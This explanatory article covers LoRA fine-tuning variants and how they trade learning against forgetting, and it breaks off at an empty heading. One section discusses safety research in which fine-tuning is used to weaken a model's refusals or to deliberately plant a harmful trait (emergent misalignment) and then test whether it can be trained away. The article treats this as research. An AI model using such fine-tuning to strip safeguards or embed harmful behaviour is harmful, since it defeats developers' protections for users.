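# Variants of LoRA fine-tuning and whether they change what a model learns

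## LoRA and the trade-off between learning and forgetting

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large language model for a new task by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), and it is now the leading alternative to retraining a whole model. Later variants, including PiSSA, DoRA, LoRA+ and VeRA, change the starting values of the added parameters, their form or how fast they train. Safety researchers also use LoRA, for example to plant a harmful trait in a model or to test how easily further training removes its refusals. Whether their results would change with a different variant depends partly on what LoRA does to a model.

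A language model is a neural network, and most of its parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix multiplies a vector (a list of numbers that represents the text at that stage of the computation) to produce a vector for the next stage. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. At each training step, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments.

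Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and storage. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

### How plain LoRA works

LoRA freezes the original weight matrix, W0, so that training never alters it. Beside W0 it places two smaller matrices, A and B, and trains only those. For an input vector x the output becomes

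W0x + (alpha/r)BAx

and the model in effect uses the matrix W0 + (alpha/r)BA. If W0 has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B expands those back to full width. The number r is the rank. The product BA is a sum of r simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output, so no amount of training can give the update more than r independent directions.

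A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size that occurs in Meta's Llama-2-7B, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is less than 0.8% as many as the original matrix. At rank 256, they have about 2.1 million together, an eighth as many.

Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model's behaviour. If G is the gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to the whole matrix, then the gradient for B is (alpha/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (alpha/r)BᵀG. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With only B at zero, the first step changes B alone, and A begins to change once B is nonzero.

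The scaling factor s is alpha/r. The experimenter picks alpha, and with Adam, the usual optimizer, changing it has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Dividing by the rank r keeps runs at different ranks comparable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the learning curves for different ranks nearly coincided early in training. It also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so training both methods at the same rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

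### Singular value decomposition

Much of the work on LoRA variants relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. The diagonal of Σ lists the singular values from largest to smallest, which are the factors by which M stretches each input direction.

The matrix diag(3,1) has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It sends the vector (1,0) to (3,0) and leaves (0,1) unchanged, so it turns a circle into an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Its singular values are 3 and 1. The singular value decomposition splits it into two rank-1 components, the leading (strongest) component diag(3,0) and the trailing component diag(0,1). Dropping the trailing component keeps nine tenths of the matrix, as usually measured by the squares of the singular values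 (9 out of 9 + 1). A real weight matrix has thousands of components, and their directions seldom line up with the coordinate axes, but the decomposition works the same way.

The example also illustrates the rank limit. A rank-1 update can turn diag(3,1) into diag(3,2) by adding diag(0,1), but it cannot produce diag(4,2), because that requires adding diag(1,1), which has rank 2. LoRA relies on Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that the changes a model needs for a new task have low rank anyway, so the limit does little harm.

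### Measuring what a model learns and what it forgets

Target performance is the model's score on the task that fine-tuning is meant to teach. Forgetting is the loss of abilities, or of skill at predicting ordinary text, that the model had before fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measure both as accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy before, using the new task for target performance and the average over a set of older tasks for forgetting.

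Researchers measure forgetting either with benchmarks unrelated to the new task or with the model's loss on general text, where a higher loss means worse prediction. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) use benchmarks for Llama-2-7B and loss on pretraining text for the much smaller RoBERTa-base. The loss can detect changes too small to alter any benchmark answer, but benchmark scores are easier to interpret. How much forgetting appears also depends on the benchmark. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, most of the damage appeared in tests where the model has to write out code, mathematics, a refusal or similar text, while multiple-choice scores fell comparatively little.

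Learning and forgetting trade off because both come from changing the weights. A learning rate of zero causes neither, and a very high one may cause a lot of both. But the amount of forgetting that accompanies a given amount of learning can vary a lot. Joshi and colleagues, who used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, found two settings of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) whose scores differed by only 1.03 percentage points on a new tool-use task but by 9.27 points on older abilities.

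### The claim that LoRA learns less and forgets less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the best-known comparison of how much LoRA and full fine-tuning learn and forget, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they tested continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and, separately, instruction tuning on question-and-answer pairs (about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics). They ran LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with alpha set to twice the rank so that the scaling factor was always 2, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science: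 HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. A higher average means the model retained more, and blind guessing would score about a third.

The title's claim is clearest in the instruction tuning on code, where an epoch is one pass through the dataset:

| Method | HumanEval, epoch 4 | Retained ability, epoch 4 | Retained ability, epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
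| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.509 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.517 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.414 |

By the end of the longest run, the retained-ability score had fallen to 0.414 with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. LoRA could have forgotten less simply because it learned less, and Biderman and colleagues themselves call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. The rank-256 run is better evidence because it allows a comparison at similar HumanEval scores. LoRA reached 0.498 at epoch 4, and full fine-tuning reached its best score, 0.497, at epoch 8. At those points, the retained-ability score was 0.631 for LoRA and 0.446 for full fine-tuning. On this dataset, at least, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning while forgetting less.

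The results were different for mathematics, where LoRA at rank 256 and full fine-tuning had almost the same retention scores after 16 epochs of instruction tuning, 0.567 and 0.559. Full fine-tuning had a slightly higher peak on GSM8K, 0.642 against 0.634. Across all four datasets, Biderman and colleagues thought it difficult to conclude that the two methods trade learning for forgetting in fundamentally different ways. This is a much more cautious claim than the paper's title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less".

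"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" suggests that rank may explain the gap in learning. The paper applies singular value decomposition to the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights during continued pretraining on code, and finds that capturing 90% of that change takes a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. It adds that a good low-rank solution may still exist even if full fine-tuning does not find one.

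Later results suggest that both parts of the claim hold only in some settings. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the experimenter tunes the learning rate and applies LoRA to all layers. They also found that it falls behind when the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results consistent with the original claim for the small model BERT, which learned several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA also ended with lower accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), by contrast, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and forgot about as much. Shuttleworth and colleagues report settings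 in which LoRA forgets more.

Some of this disagreement is due to the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced the pattern in Llama-2-7B when they gave each method the rate that maximised its mathematics score. At lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and forgot less. So it seems fair to say that LoRA forgets less when the learning rate is chosen only for performance on the new task, but doubtful that this is true of the methods in general.

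### Why safety researchers care

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests before anyone else fine-tunes them. Refusal is then an existing ability that later training can weaken, even when the new data are harmless. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, a drastic loss of earlier abilities, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes a similar view. A common measure is the harmful rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge model labels unsafe.

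Losing refusals may not be quite like forgetting other abilities. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an explanation that refusals are fragile because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, which later training can easily alter. If that is right, a method could preserve common-sense reasoning and still lose refusals. But Joshi and colleagues included refusal and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) among their nine older abilities, and found that most of the nine rose and fell together across training settings.

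When researchers plant a harmful trait on purpose, the harm is something the model learns rather than forgets. In work on emergent misalignment, for example, they fine-tune a model on a narrow harmful dataset and then look for broad harmful behaviour. A method that learns less and forgets less would make the planted trait look weaker, and in a different experiment it would make the loss of refusals look milder. If researchers then try to train the planted trait away, the trait is the older behaviour, and a method that forgets little will tend to keep it.

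Whether a safety finding made with one LoRA variant holds with another depends on the kind of finding, because changing the method can alter a finding's direction, its size or the ranking of the methods it compares. Comparisons of plain LoRA with full fine-tuning provide an example of each kind of change, but they cannot show that one LoRA variant differs from another.

A change of direction means that an effect disappears or reverses. In the BERT experiments, full fine-tuning on later tasks lowered the model's score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, by 21.4 points, while under LoRA the score rose slightly. A change of size means that the effect keeps its direction but becomes larger or smaller. In the code experiments of Biderman and colleagues, every method caused forgetting, but by very different amounts. A change of size may not matter much for a claim that fine-tuning can weaken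 refusals, but it matters a great deal for an estimate of how dangerous a given dataset is.

Rankings are the easiest of these to upset, because a small shift can reverse the order of two methods with similar scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training a classifier of unsafe prompts. LoRA at first trailed by about two points. After the experimenters selected a learning rate for each method, LoRA gained 1.88 points and full fine-tuning lost 0.56, which put LoRA ahead, 84.45% to 84.07%. The final gap is small enough to count as a tie, and most of the original gap came from the learning rate.

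## How the variants are built

LoRA's formula leaves open the starting values of A and B, how the update combines with W0, the scaling factor and the learning rate for each matrix. Each variant changes one of these and mostly keeps the rest. Some changes let a model reach weights that plain LoRA could not produce at the same rank. Others change only the path training takes, so a plain LoRA run with different settings might reproduce their effect.

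In the formulas below, W0 has d rows and k columns, as before, although some of the original papers swap d and k. Plain LoRA trains (d + k)r numbers for each weight matrix.

### PiSSA and the residual matrix

Plain LoRA's early gradients are small or point in random directions because B starts at zero and A starts at random values. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024) argue in *PiSSA* that this wastes the first part of training, and they report that LoRA often stayed near its starting point in their runs. Their method, principal singular values and singular vectors adaptation (PiSSA), initializes A and B from W0's largest singular values and their singular vectors.

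PiSSA first computes the singular value decomposition W0 = UΣVᵀ and keeps the r leading components, written Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ. It then sets

B = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A = √ΣᵣVᵣᵀ

The square roots divide the strength of each component evenly between the two matrices, and the product BA equals the leading components of W0. Adding this product to W0 would count those components twice, so PiSSA subtracts them from the frozen part. The result is the residual matrix, W0 − BA, and the model computes with

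(W0 − BA) + BA

The residual matrix is W0 minus the starting value of sBA, where s is the scaling factor. Before the first training step, the residual matrix plus sBA therefore equals W0, and the model's behavior is unchanged. Training then changes A and B while the residual matrix stays fixed. Meng and colleagues set alpha equal to the rank, which makes s equal to 1. Plain LoRA fits the same description, but its BA starts at zero, so its residual matrix is W0.

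For the weight matrix diag(3,1) at rank 1, the leading component is diag(3,0). PiSSA trains this component, starting with B as the column (√3, 0) and A as the row (√3, 0), and freezes the remainder, diag(0,1).

Meng and colleagues argue that training the leading components should resemble full fine-tuning more closely than training a random pair of matrices does, because these are the directions in which the matrix has most effect on its input. As evidence, they show that PiSSA's loss on a mathematics dataset fell quickly during the first 100 steps, and that its gradient size followed a trend similar to that of full fine-tuning. They also started A and B from leading, middle and trailing components in three different models, and the leading ones gave the lowest training loss and the best mathematics scores. These results do not quite isolate the effect of direction, because leading components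 also make A and B larger at the start, so the same step in either matrix changes the product BA by more. The main experiments did not adjust for this, since they used the same learning rate for every method.

PiSSA also reduces the errors from quantization, in which experimenters save memory by compressing the frozen weights, often to four bits each. PiSSA keeps the largest components uncompressed in A and B, and the residual matrix is easier to compress because its values span a narrower range. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the error by 19.4% on average compared with quantizing W0 directly. Quantized PiSSA and quantized plain LoRA therefore start from slightly different models, even though the unquantized versions start from the same one.

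The decomposition takes little time. In tests by Meng and colleagues, an exact decomposition took about 435 seconds and a randomised approximation took less than 25.

The residual matrix can cause errors when the trained files are shared. Suppose training changes BA from diag(3,0) to diag(4,0), making the fine-tuned matrix diag(4,1). A user who adds the saved BA to the original diag(3,1), as with plain LoRA, gets diag(7,1). Meng and colleagues recommend storing the trained BA minus the starting BA. Each has rank r, so the difference can have rank up to 2r, and the stored matrices are twice as large.

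This doubling also means that PiSSA and plain LoRA can reach different sets of final weights at the same rank. Starting from diag(3,1), plain LoRA at rank 1 can reach diag(3,2), but PiSSA cannot, because BA would have to equal diag(3,2) − diag(0,1) = diag(3,1), which has rank 2. PiSSA at rank 1 can reach diag(0,2) by training BA from diag(3,0) to diag(0,1), but plain LoRA cannot, because the total change, diag(−3,1), has rank 2. Plain LoRA at rank 2r can reach everything PiSSA can reach at rank r.

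### MiLoRA and the trailing components

*MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead initializes A and B from the r components with the smallest singular values, again putting the square root of each singular value into both matrices, and freezes the rest. For diag(3,1), B starts as the column (0, 1), A starts as the row (0, 1), and the frozen residual matrix is diag(3,0).

Both papers describe the leading components as the essential part of the matrix and the trailing ones as noisy or less essential. Meng and colleagues conclude that training should therefore act on the leading components, while Wang and colleagues conclude that it should avoid them, so that new learning interferes less with what the model learned in pretraining. Each paper's own comparison, which trained all methods at the same learning rate, favoured its own method.

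Wang and colleagues justify MiLoRA by describing the trailing components as holding noisy or "long-tail" information, meaning information that is rarely needed. But if a model stores uncommon facts or seldom-used behaviour there, MiLoRA starts training where it could overwrite them. The rationale also does not settle the empirical question of whether refusals of harmful requests depend more on leading or on trailing components.

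Freezing the 3 does not guarantee that it stays 3 in the fine-tuned matrix. The frozen matrix doesn't change, but training can move A and B into its directions, so that their product adds to it. If A becomes the row (0.5, 1) and B the column (0.5, 1), the fine-tuned matrix has rows (3.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the 3 has become 3.25. Wang and colleagues considered forcing the trained part to stay perpendicular to the frozen part throughout training, but chose to guide it only through its starting point, which is simpler and more flexible.

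MiLoRA can reach different weights from plain LoRA for the same reason PiSSA can. At rank 1, MiLoRA can produce diag(3,2), which PiSSA cannot. It cannot produce diag(4,1), because BA would have to equal diag(1,1), which has rank 2.

MiLoRA's starting matrices are also smaller than PiSSA's. MiLoRA builds them from the trailing singular values, which can be very small in a large weight matrix. A singular value of 0.0001, for example, gives entries in A and B no larger than 0.01. If A and B both started at exactly zero, neither would ever train, and MiLoRA starts much closer to that point than PiSSA does.

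### OLoRA and LoRA-GA

OLoRA also starts from W0 and freezes a residual matrix, but it uses QR decomposition, which takes less compute. This factorization writes W0 as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has zeros below its diagonal. B starts as the first r columns of Q, and A starts as the first r rows of R. Giving B perpendicular starting directions is meant to make training faster and more stable.

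For diag(3,1), OLoRA trains diag(3,0), as PiSSA does, but it sets B to (1, 0) and A to (3, 0) instead of splitting the 3 evenly between them. The two methods match here partly because the larger entry comes first. QR decomposition takes the columns in their existing order instead of sorting them by strength, so for diag(1,3) OLoRA would train the 1, while PiSSA would train the 3.

LoRA-GA takes its starting values from the new task instead. Before training, it computes the gradient G of the loss with respect to the whole matrix on a small batch of the fine-tuning data. In general, one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η changes the update sBA by approximately

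−ηs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

The term GAᵀA keeps the part of G that acts on A's input directions, and BBᵀG keeps the part that acts on B's output directions. LoRA-GA sets A to the input directions of the r leading components of G, and B to the output directions of the next r. The two terms then reproduce the 2r leading components of G, up to a scale, which is as close as a first step at rank r can come to full fine-tuning's first step. A residual matrix again keeps the model's initial behaviour unchanged.

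In a safety experiment, a harmful dataset would influence LoRA-GA's starting directions as well as its training, whereas PiSSA and MiLoRA start A and B from the same values whatever the dataset.

### CorDA and LoRA-Null

MiLoRA uses only the weights to determine which directions are safe to change. But a component's effect also depends on how often inputs activate it, so a weak component that nearly every input activates may matter more than a strong one that ordinary text never does. CorDA and LoRA-Null therefore use the input vectors each weight matrix receives when the model processes text representing its old knowledge.

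*LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CorDA as a singular value decomposition of the weights guided by a covariance matrix, C, computed from such text. C records how strongly the text uses each input direction. CorDA decomposes W0C instead of W0, so that heavily used directions count for more, and then multiplies by the inverse of C to recover the original scale. To preserve old knowledge, it trains the trailing components and freezes the rest. CorDA also has a mode for learning the new task, which uses text from that task and trains the leading components, so a report of an experiment with CorDA is incomplete unless it states the mode.

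LoRA-Null relies on the idea of a null space. If the columns of a matrix X are the input vectors from the old text, then A lies in the null space of X when AX = 0. None of those inputs would then get through A, and the update BA would have no effect on them. With real text hardly any direction goes completely unused, so Tang and colleagues settle for the directions that the sample uses least. Their procedure for each weight matrix is as follows:

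1. Run 256 examples from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, through the model and collect the input vectors as the columns of X.
2. Decompose X and keep the r input directions with the smallest singular values.
3. Project W0 onto those directions, which leaves only the part of W0 that responds to them.
4. Decompose this part, split it into B and A with square roots as in PiSSA, and freeze W0 − BA.

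The three protective methods differ in how they choose which directions to train. MiLoRA considers only a direction's strength in W0, LoRA-Null considers only how much the old text uses it, and CorDA considers both. Suppose that W0 is diag(3,1) and that the old text uses the second input direction much more than the first, so that C is diag(1,100). MiLoRA trains the 1 because it is the weaker component, and LoRA-Null trains the 3 because the first direction is the least used. CorDA decomposes W0C = diag(3,100), in which the smaller component belongs to the first direction, so it also trains the 3. If the text uses the second direction only slightly more, so that C is diag(1,2), then W0C is diag(3,2) and CorDA trains the 1, while LoRA-Null still trains the 3.

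Tang and colleagues offer one version of LoRA-Null that trains both A and B (v1) and another that freezes A and trains only B (v2). Freezing A preserves its null-space property. As long as AX stays close to zero, BAX does too, whatever values B takes. Training A can move it out of the null space.

For example, suppose the old text uses only the first input direction of diag(3,1). LoRA-Null starts with A as the row (0, 1) and B as the column (0, 1), and freezes diag(3,0). The original matrix sends the input (1, 0) to (3, 0). If training moves A to (0.2, 1), the same input gives (3, 0.2), so the model's response to old text has changed. If A stays at (0, 1), the input (1, 0) still gives (3, 0) whatever values B takes.

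Freezing A leaves only dr trainable numbers per matrix. In the Llama-2-7B experiments of Tang and colleagues, this cut the total at rank 128 from 320 million to 174 million. They cite earlier work in which training B alone did about as well as training both matrices, but in their own experiments, plain LoRA with a frozen random A scored 35.63 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 42.99 when both matrices were trained.

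With A frozen, the residual matrix also no longer affects what the model can learn. If B₀ is the starting value of B, the fine-tuned weights are W0 + (B − B₀)A, an ordinary rank-r update that plain LoRA could also produce. v2 is distinctive because of its choice of input directions, not its nonzero start.

The guarantee covers only inputs that are in the sample or much like those in it. Factual questions represent world knowledge reasonably well but not harmful requests, and a direction that is barely active on trivia questions could be necessary for recognising a harmful request. Protecting refusals would presumably require including harmful prompts and refusals in the sample.

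### DoRA and the split between magnitude and direction

The variants so far change where training begins. DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, changes the form of the update. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length, which they call its magnitude, and a direction. The fine-tuned matrix is

m × (W0 + BA) / ‖W0 + BA‖

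where ‖·‖ gives the length of each column and m holds one trainable length per column. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, and multiplying by m sets a new length. DoRA trains m, A and B and freezes W0. It starts m at the column lengths of W0, and A and B as plain LoRA does, so that the model again begins unchanged.

Suppose a column of W0 is (3, 4). Its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). If BA adds (5, 2), plain LoRA produces the column (8, 6), which points in a new direction and is twice as long. DoRA divides (8, 6) by its length of 10 to get the direction (0.8, 0.6), then multiplies that by m. If m is still 5, the column becomes (4, 3), so only the direction has changed. If training has raised m to 5.5, the column becomes (4.4, 3.3).

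The idea came from a comparison of plain LoRA with full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned VL-BART, a model that handles both images and text, on four tasks and examined its attention matrices at four points in training. For each matrix they calculated the average change in column length and the average change in direction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new columns. They then looked at how the two changes went together across layers and training steps:

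| Method | Correlation between change in length and change in direction |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.83 |
| DoRA | −0.31 |

In LoRA, matrices whose columns turned more also had larger changes in column length. In full fine-tuning, they tended to have smaller ones. Liu and colleagues infer that LoRA cannot easily make a large change in direction with a small change in length, or the reverse, and that separating the two makes this easier. The correlations are clear, but they come from one fairly small model, and it is conjecture that they reflect a difference in learning capacity. DoRA could show a negative correlation, as full fine-tuning does, without learning any better than LoRA.

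The formula explains why DoRA's correlation is lower. The part of a gradient that points along a column changes the column's length, and the part that points across it changes its direction. For a gradient of a given size, the larger one part is, the smaller the other must be. Liu and colleagues also argue that training becomes more stable because the gradient for the direction excludes the part that points along the current column. Computing this gradient exactly takes extra memory, so they treat the column lengths in the denominator as constants. This saves about 24% of training memory on LLaMA-7B and changes accuracy by only 0.2 points, but according to their equations, the gradient then no longer excludes that part. They used this shortcut in all their later experiments, so at least this part of the stability argument does not apply to the version of DoRA behind the paper's results.

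*MAP* (2025) argues that splitting a matrix's direction into columns has no clear theoretical basis, and proposes a different way to separate magnitude from direction. Implementations also differ in which way they split the matrix. The DoRA paper uses one length per column, and so one per input. *Scaling DoRA* (Zelenin and Zhuravlyova, 2026) uses one length per row, and so one per output. The two versions can produce different weights from the same A and B, so an exact replication would need to specify which it used.

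DoRA can reach every final matrix that plain LoRA can reach at the same rank, since training could set m to the column lengths of W0 + BA. It can also reach matrices that plain LoRA can't. For example, doubling m turns diag(3,1) into diag(6,2), a change of rank 2, without changing A or B. It is less clear how much of this freedom training uses. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova note that in practice the factors DoRA rescales the weights by stay close to 1, which suggests results not far from plain LoRA's form. But LoRA updates are often small too, so even a 1% rescaling of W0 may matter by comparison.

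DoRA adds few trainable parameters to LoRA. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, it trains 4,096 lengths in addition to LoRA's 131,072 numbers. The increase in computation can be larger, because common software builds the full-size product BA to measure the lengths.

### VeRA and frozen random matrices

VeRA, or vector-based random matrix adaptation, trains far fewer numbers than LoRA. In *VeRA*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023) were concerned with services that keep a separately fine-tuned model for every user. They estimate that applying LoRA at rank 16 to two matrices in each layer of GPT-3 takes 288 megabytes per model, or about 275 terabytes for a million users.

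Their solution is to fill A and B with random numbers, freeze both, and share the same pair across all the adapted layers. Each layer trains only two vectors. One, b, has an entry for each of the d outputs. The other has an entry for each of the r intermediate numbers; it is called c here, because d already stands for the number of rows. The output becomes

W0x + diag(b)B diag(c)Ax

A turns an input into r numbers. The vector c scales each number, B expands them to d outputs, and b scales each output. When training starts, b is zero, so the update is zero, and every entry of c has the same nonzero value, such as 0.1.

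VeRA cuts the number of trainable parameters per matrix from (d + k)r to d + r. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is a drop from 131,072 to 4,112. Each additional rank adds one trainable parameter instead of 8,192, so VeRA can use much higher ranks than LoRA. Kopiczko and colleagues used 1,024 for RoBERTa-base. The seed of the random number generator is enough to recreate A and B, so they don't have to be stored. In the GPT-3 example, storage falls from 288 to 10.5 megabytes per model.

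VeRA trains fewer numbers than plain LoRA, but it is less flexible. At rank 1, for example, if A is frozen as the row (1, 1) and B as the column (1, −1), both rows of the update are multiples of (1, 1) whatever the values of b and c. Plain LoRA could add diag(0,1) to diag(3,1), but this VeRA update cannot, because it would need the row (0, 1). At higher ranks VeRA can mix more random directions, but it still has only d + r numbers to control them. Every VeRA update at rank r has rank at most r, so plain LoRA can produce it too. These updates are only a small part of those plain LoRA can produce at the same rank.

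Rank therefore means different things in the two methods. Raising it in plain LoRA adds directions that training can choose, while raising it in VeRA adds random directions that training can only strengthen, weaken or switch off. At equal rank, VeRA has far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, so it needs a much higher rank to have the same number.

### LoRA+ and the learning rate for B

LoRA+ keeps the formula and the starting values but gives B a higher learning rate than A. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) base this on the model's width, n, the number of entries in the vectors that pass between its layers (about 4,000 in Llama-7B).

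Intuitively, A combines n inputs, while B combines only r. If every entry of A changes by a small amount, n small effects can add up in the output. Changes to B are not amplified in this way, so a learning rate that is safe for A is too low for B.

Hayou and colleagues show this in a toy model with rank 1 and a single output, where b is one number, a is a vector of n numbers and the model computes (w + baᵀ)x. If U is the error on the training example, and the learning rates are η_a and η_b, then one step changes the output by

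−η_a b²‖x‖²U − η_b(aᵀx)²U

plus a term that arises because a and b change at the same time. The part before the second minus sign comes from training a, and the remaining part comes from training b. The squared length ‖x‖² grows in proportion to n, since x has n entries. For both matrices to contribute, neither part should vanish or explode as n grows.

A single learning rate cannot keep both contributions at a constant size as the model's width n grows. Balancing them requires a rate proportional to 1/√n, but b starts at zero and at that rate grows only to about 1/√n, so both contributions shrink. They stay constant if η_a is proportional to 1/n and η_b is independent of n. A more general argument, for deeper networks trained with Adam, gives the same result, but it assumes a single training example and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out some technical conditions.

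Taken literally, the theory implies that the ratio between the two rates should grow in proportion to n, but it leaves the constant unspecified. In practice the best ratios were far smaller than n. They were about 2 to 4 for Llama-7B. For RoBERTa-base they were about 4 to 8 when A started at random values and B at zero, and about 16 when the two roles were reversed. Llama is much wider than RoBERTa-base, so its ratio should have been larger if width were all that mattered. On one of the easier tasks, equal rates were nearly optimal for Llama. The theory seems right about which matrix should train faster, but it can't be used to set the ratio. Hayou and colleagues recommend fixing a ratio and tuning one of the two rates, which takes no more work than tuning plain LoRA.

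With Adam, LoRA+ with ratio λ is almost equivalent to plain LoRA with alpha multiplied by λ. Adam's steps hardly depend on the scale of the gradient, so training B at λ times the ordinary rate has the same effect as training it at the ordinary rate and multiplying the product BA by λ. Because B starts at zero, the starting point is also the same. The two methods differ only through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, and a small constant in Adam's formula.

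### rsLoRA and the scaling factor

rsLoRA, or rank-stabilized LoRA, changes a single number. Plain LoRA multiplies BA by alpha/r, and Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that the scaling factor should be alpha/√r. With alpha at 16, the two factors are 1 and 4 at rank 16, and 0.0625 and 1 at rank 256.

The first step of gradient descent moves B from zero to −ηsGAᵀ, so the update sBA becomes −ηs²GAᵀA. The matrix AᵀA is a sum of r random terms of similar size, so it grows in proportion to r, and the update grows in proportion to s²r. If s is alpha/r, then s²r is alpha²/r, and going from rank 16 to rank 256 makes the first update 16 times smaller. If s is alpha/√r, then s²r is alpha² at every rank. Kalajdzievski proves that, as the rank goes to infinity, only a scaling factor proportional to 1/√r keeps both the outputs and the gradients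 from exploding or vanishing.

To test this, Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. With alpha/r, the loss was about the same at every rank, and the gradients became much smaller as the rank rose. With alpha/√r, the gradients stayed about the same size and higher ranks reached a lower loss. On this view, Hu and colleagues concluded too quickly that very low ranks are enough, because their scaling factor kept higher ranks from performing better.

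Kalajdzievski tried a range of learning rates for plain LoRA at rank 4, and none matched high-rank rsLoRA. This is good evidence that the additional rank helps, but weaker evidence that the scaling factor does, because rsLoRA might just train faster. Raising the learning rate for plain LoRA at high rank would have tested this more directly.

The argument also depends on the optimizer. Adam's first step changes each entry of B by about the same amount regardless of the gradient's size, so the update grows roughly in proportion to sr instead of s²r. Scaling by alpha/r therefore keeps the first step constant across ranks, which fits what Thinking Machines found: the learning curves for different ranks nearly coincide early in training.

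At any fixed rank, rsLoRA is plain LoRA with alpha multiplied by √r, so the scaling factor is more informative than the variant's name. For example, Biderman and colleagues used a fixed factor of 2, which at rank 256 is twice rsLoRA's factor with alpha at 16.

### What each variant can change

The table compares the variants with plain LoRA at the same rank. The third column covers the weights that training could produce in principle, but two methods that can reach the same weights may still end up with different ones. If a variant trains both A and B from a nonzero start, its total change can have rank up to 2r. It can then reach some weights that plain LoRA cannot, but it cannot reach all the weights that plain LoRA can.

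| Variant | What it changes | Can it reach the same final weights as plain LoRA? | Trainable parameters per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | Starts from the leading components of W0 | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
| MiLoRA | Starts from the trailing components of W0 | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
| OLoRA | Starts from a QR decomposition of W0 | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
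| LoRA-GA | Starts from the first gradient on the new data | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
| CorDA | Starts from components of W0 weighted by their use in sample text | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
| LoRA-Null v1 | Starts from input directions that sample text uses least | Some of them, and some others | (d + k)r |
| LoRA-Null v2 | Same start as v1, with A frozen | Only those that use A's fixed input directions | dr |
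| DoRA | Trains the length of each column separately | All of them, and some others | (d + k)r + k |
| VeRA | Freezes shared random A and B, trains two scaling vectors | Only a small part of them | d + r |
| LoRA+ | Trains B at a higher learning rate than A | All of them, and no others | (d + k)r |
| rsLoRA | Scales the update by alpha/√r | All of them, and no others | (d + k)r |

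## What theory predicts about starting points and step sizes

Each LoRA variant's formula determines exactly which final weights it can reach. The data, the optimizer and the learning rate determine which of those weights training tends to reach. Theory covers only part of this process, mainly the first steps of training and the behaviour of very wide networks.

### Which weights a variant can reach

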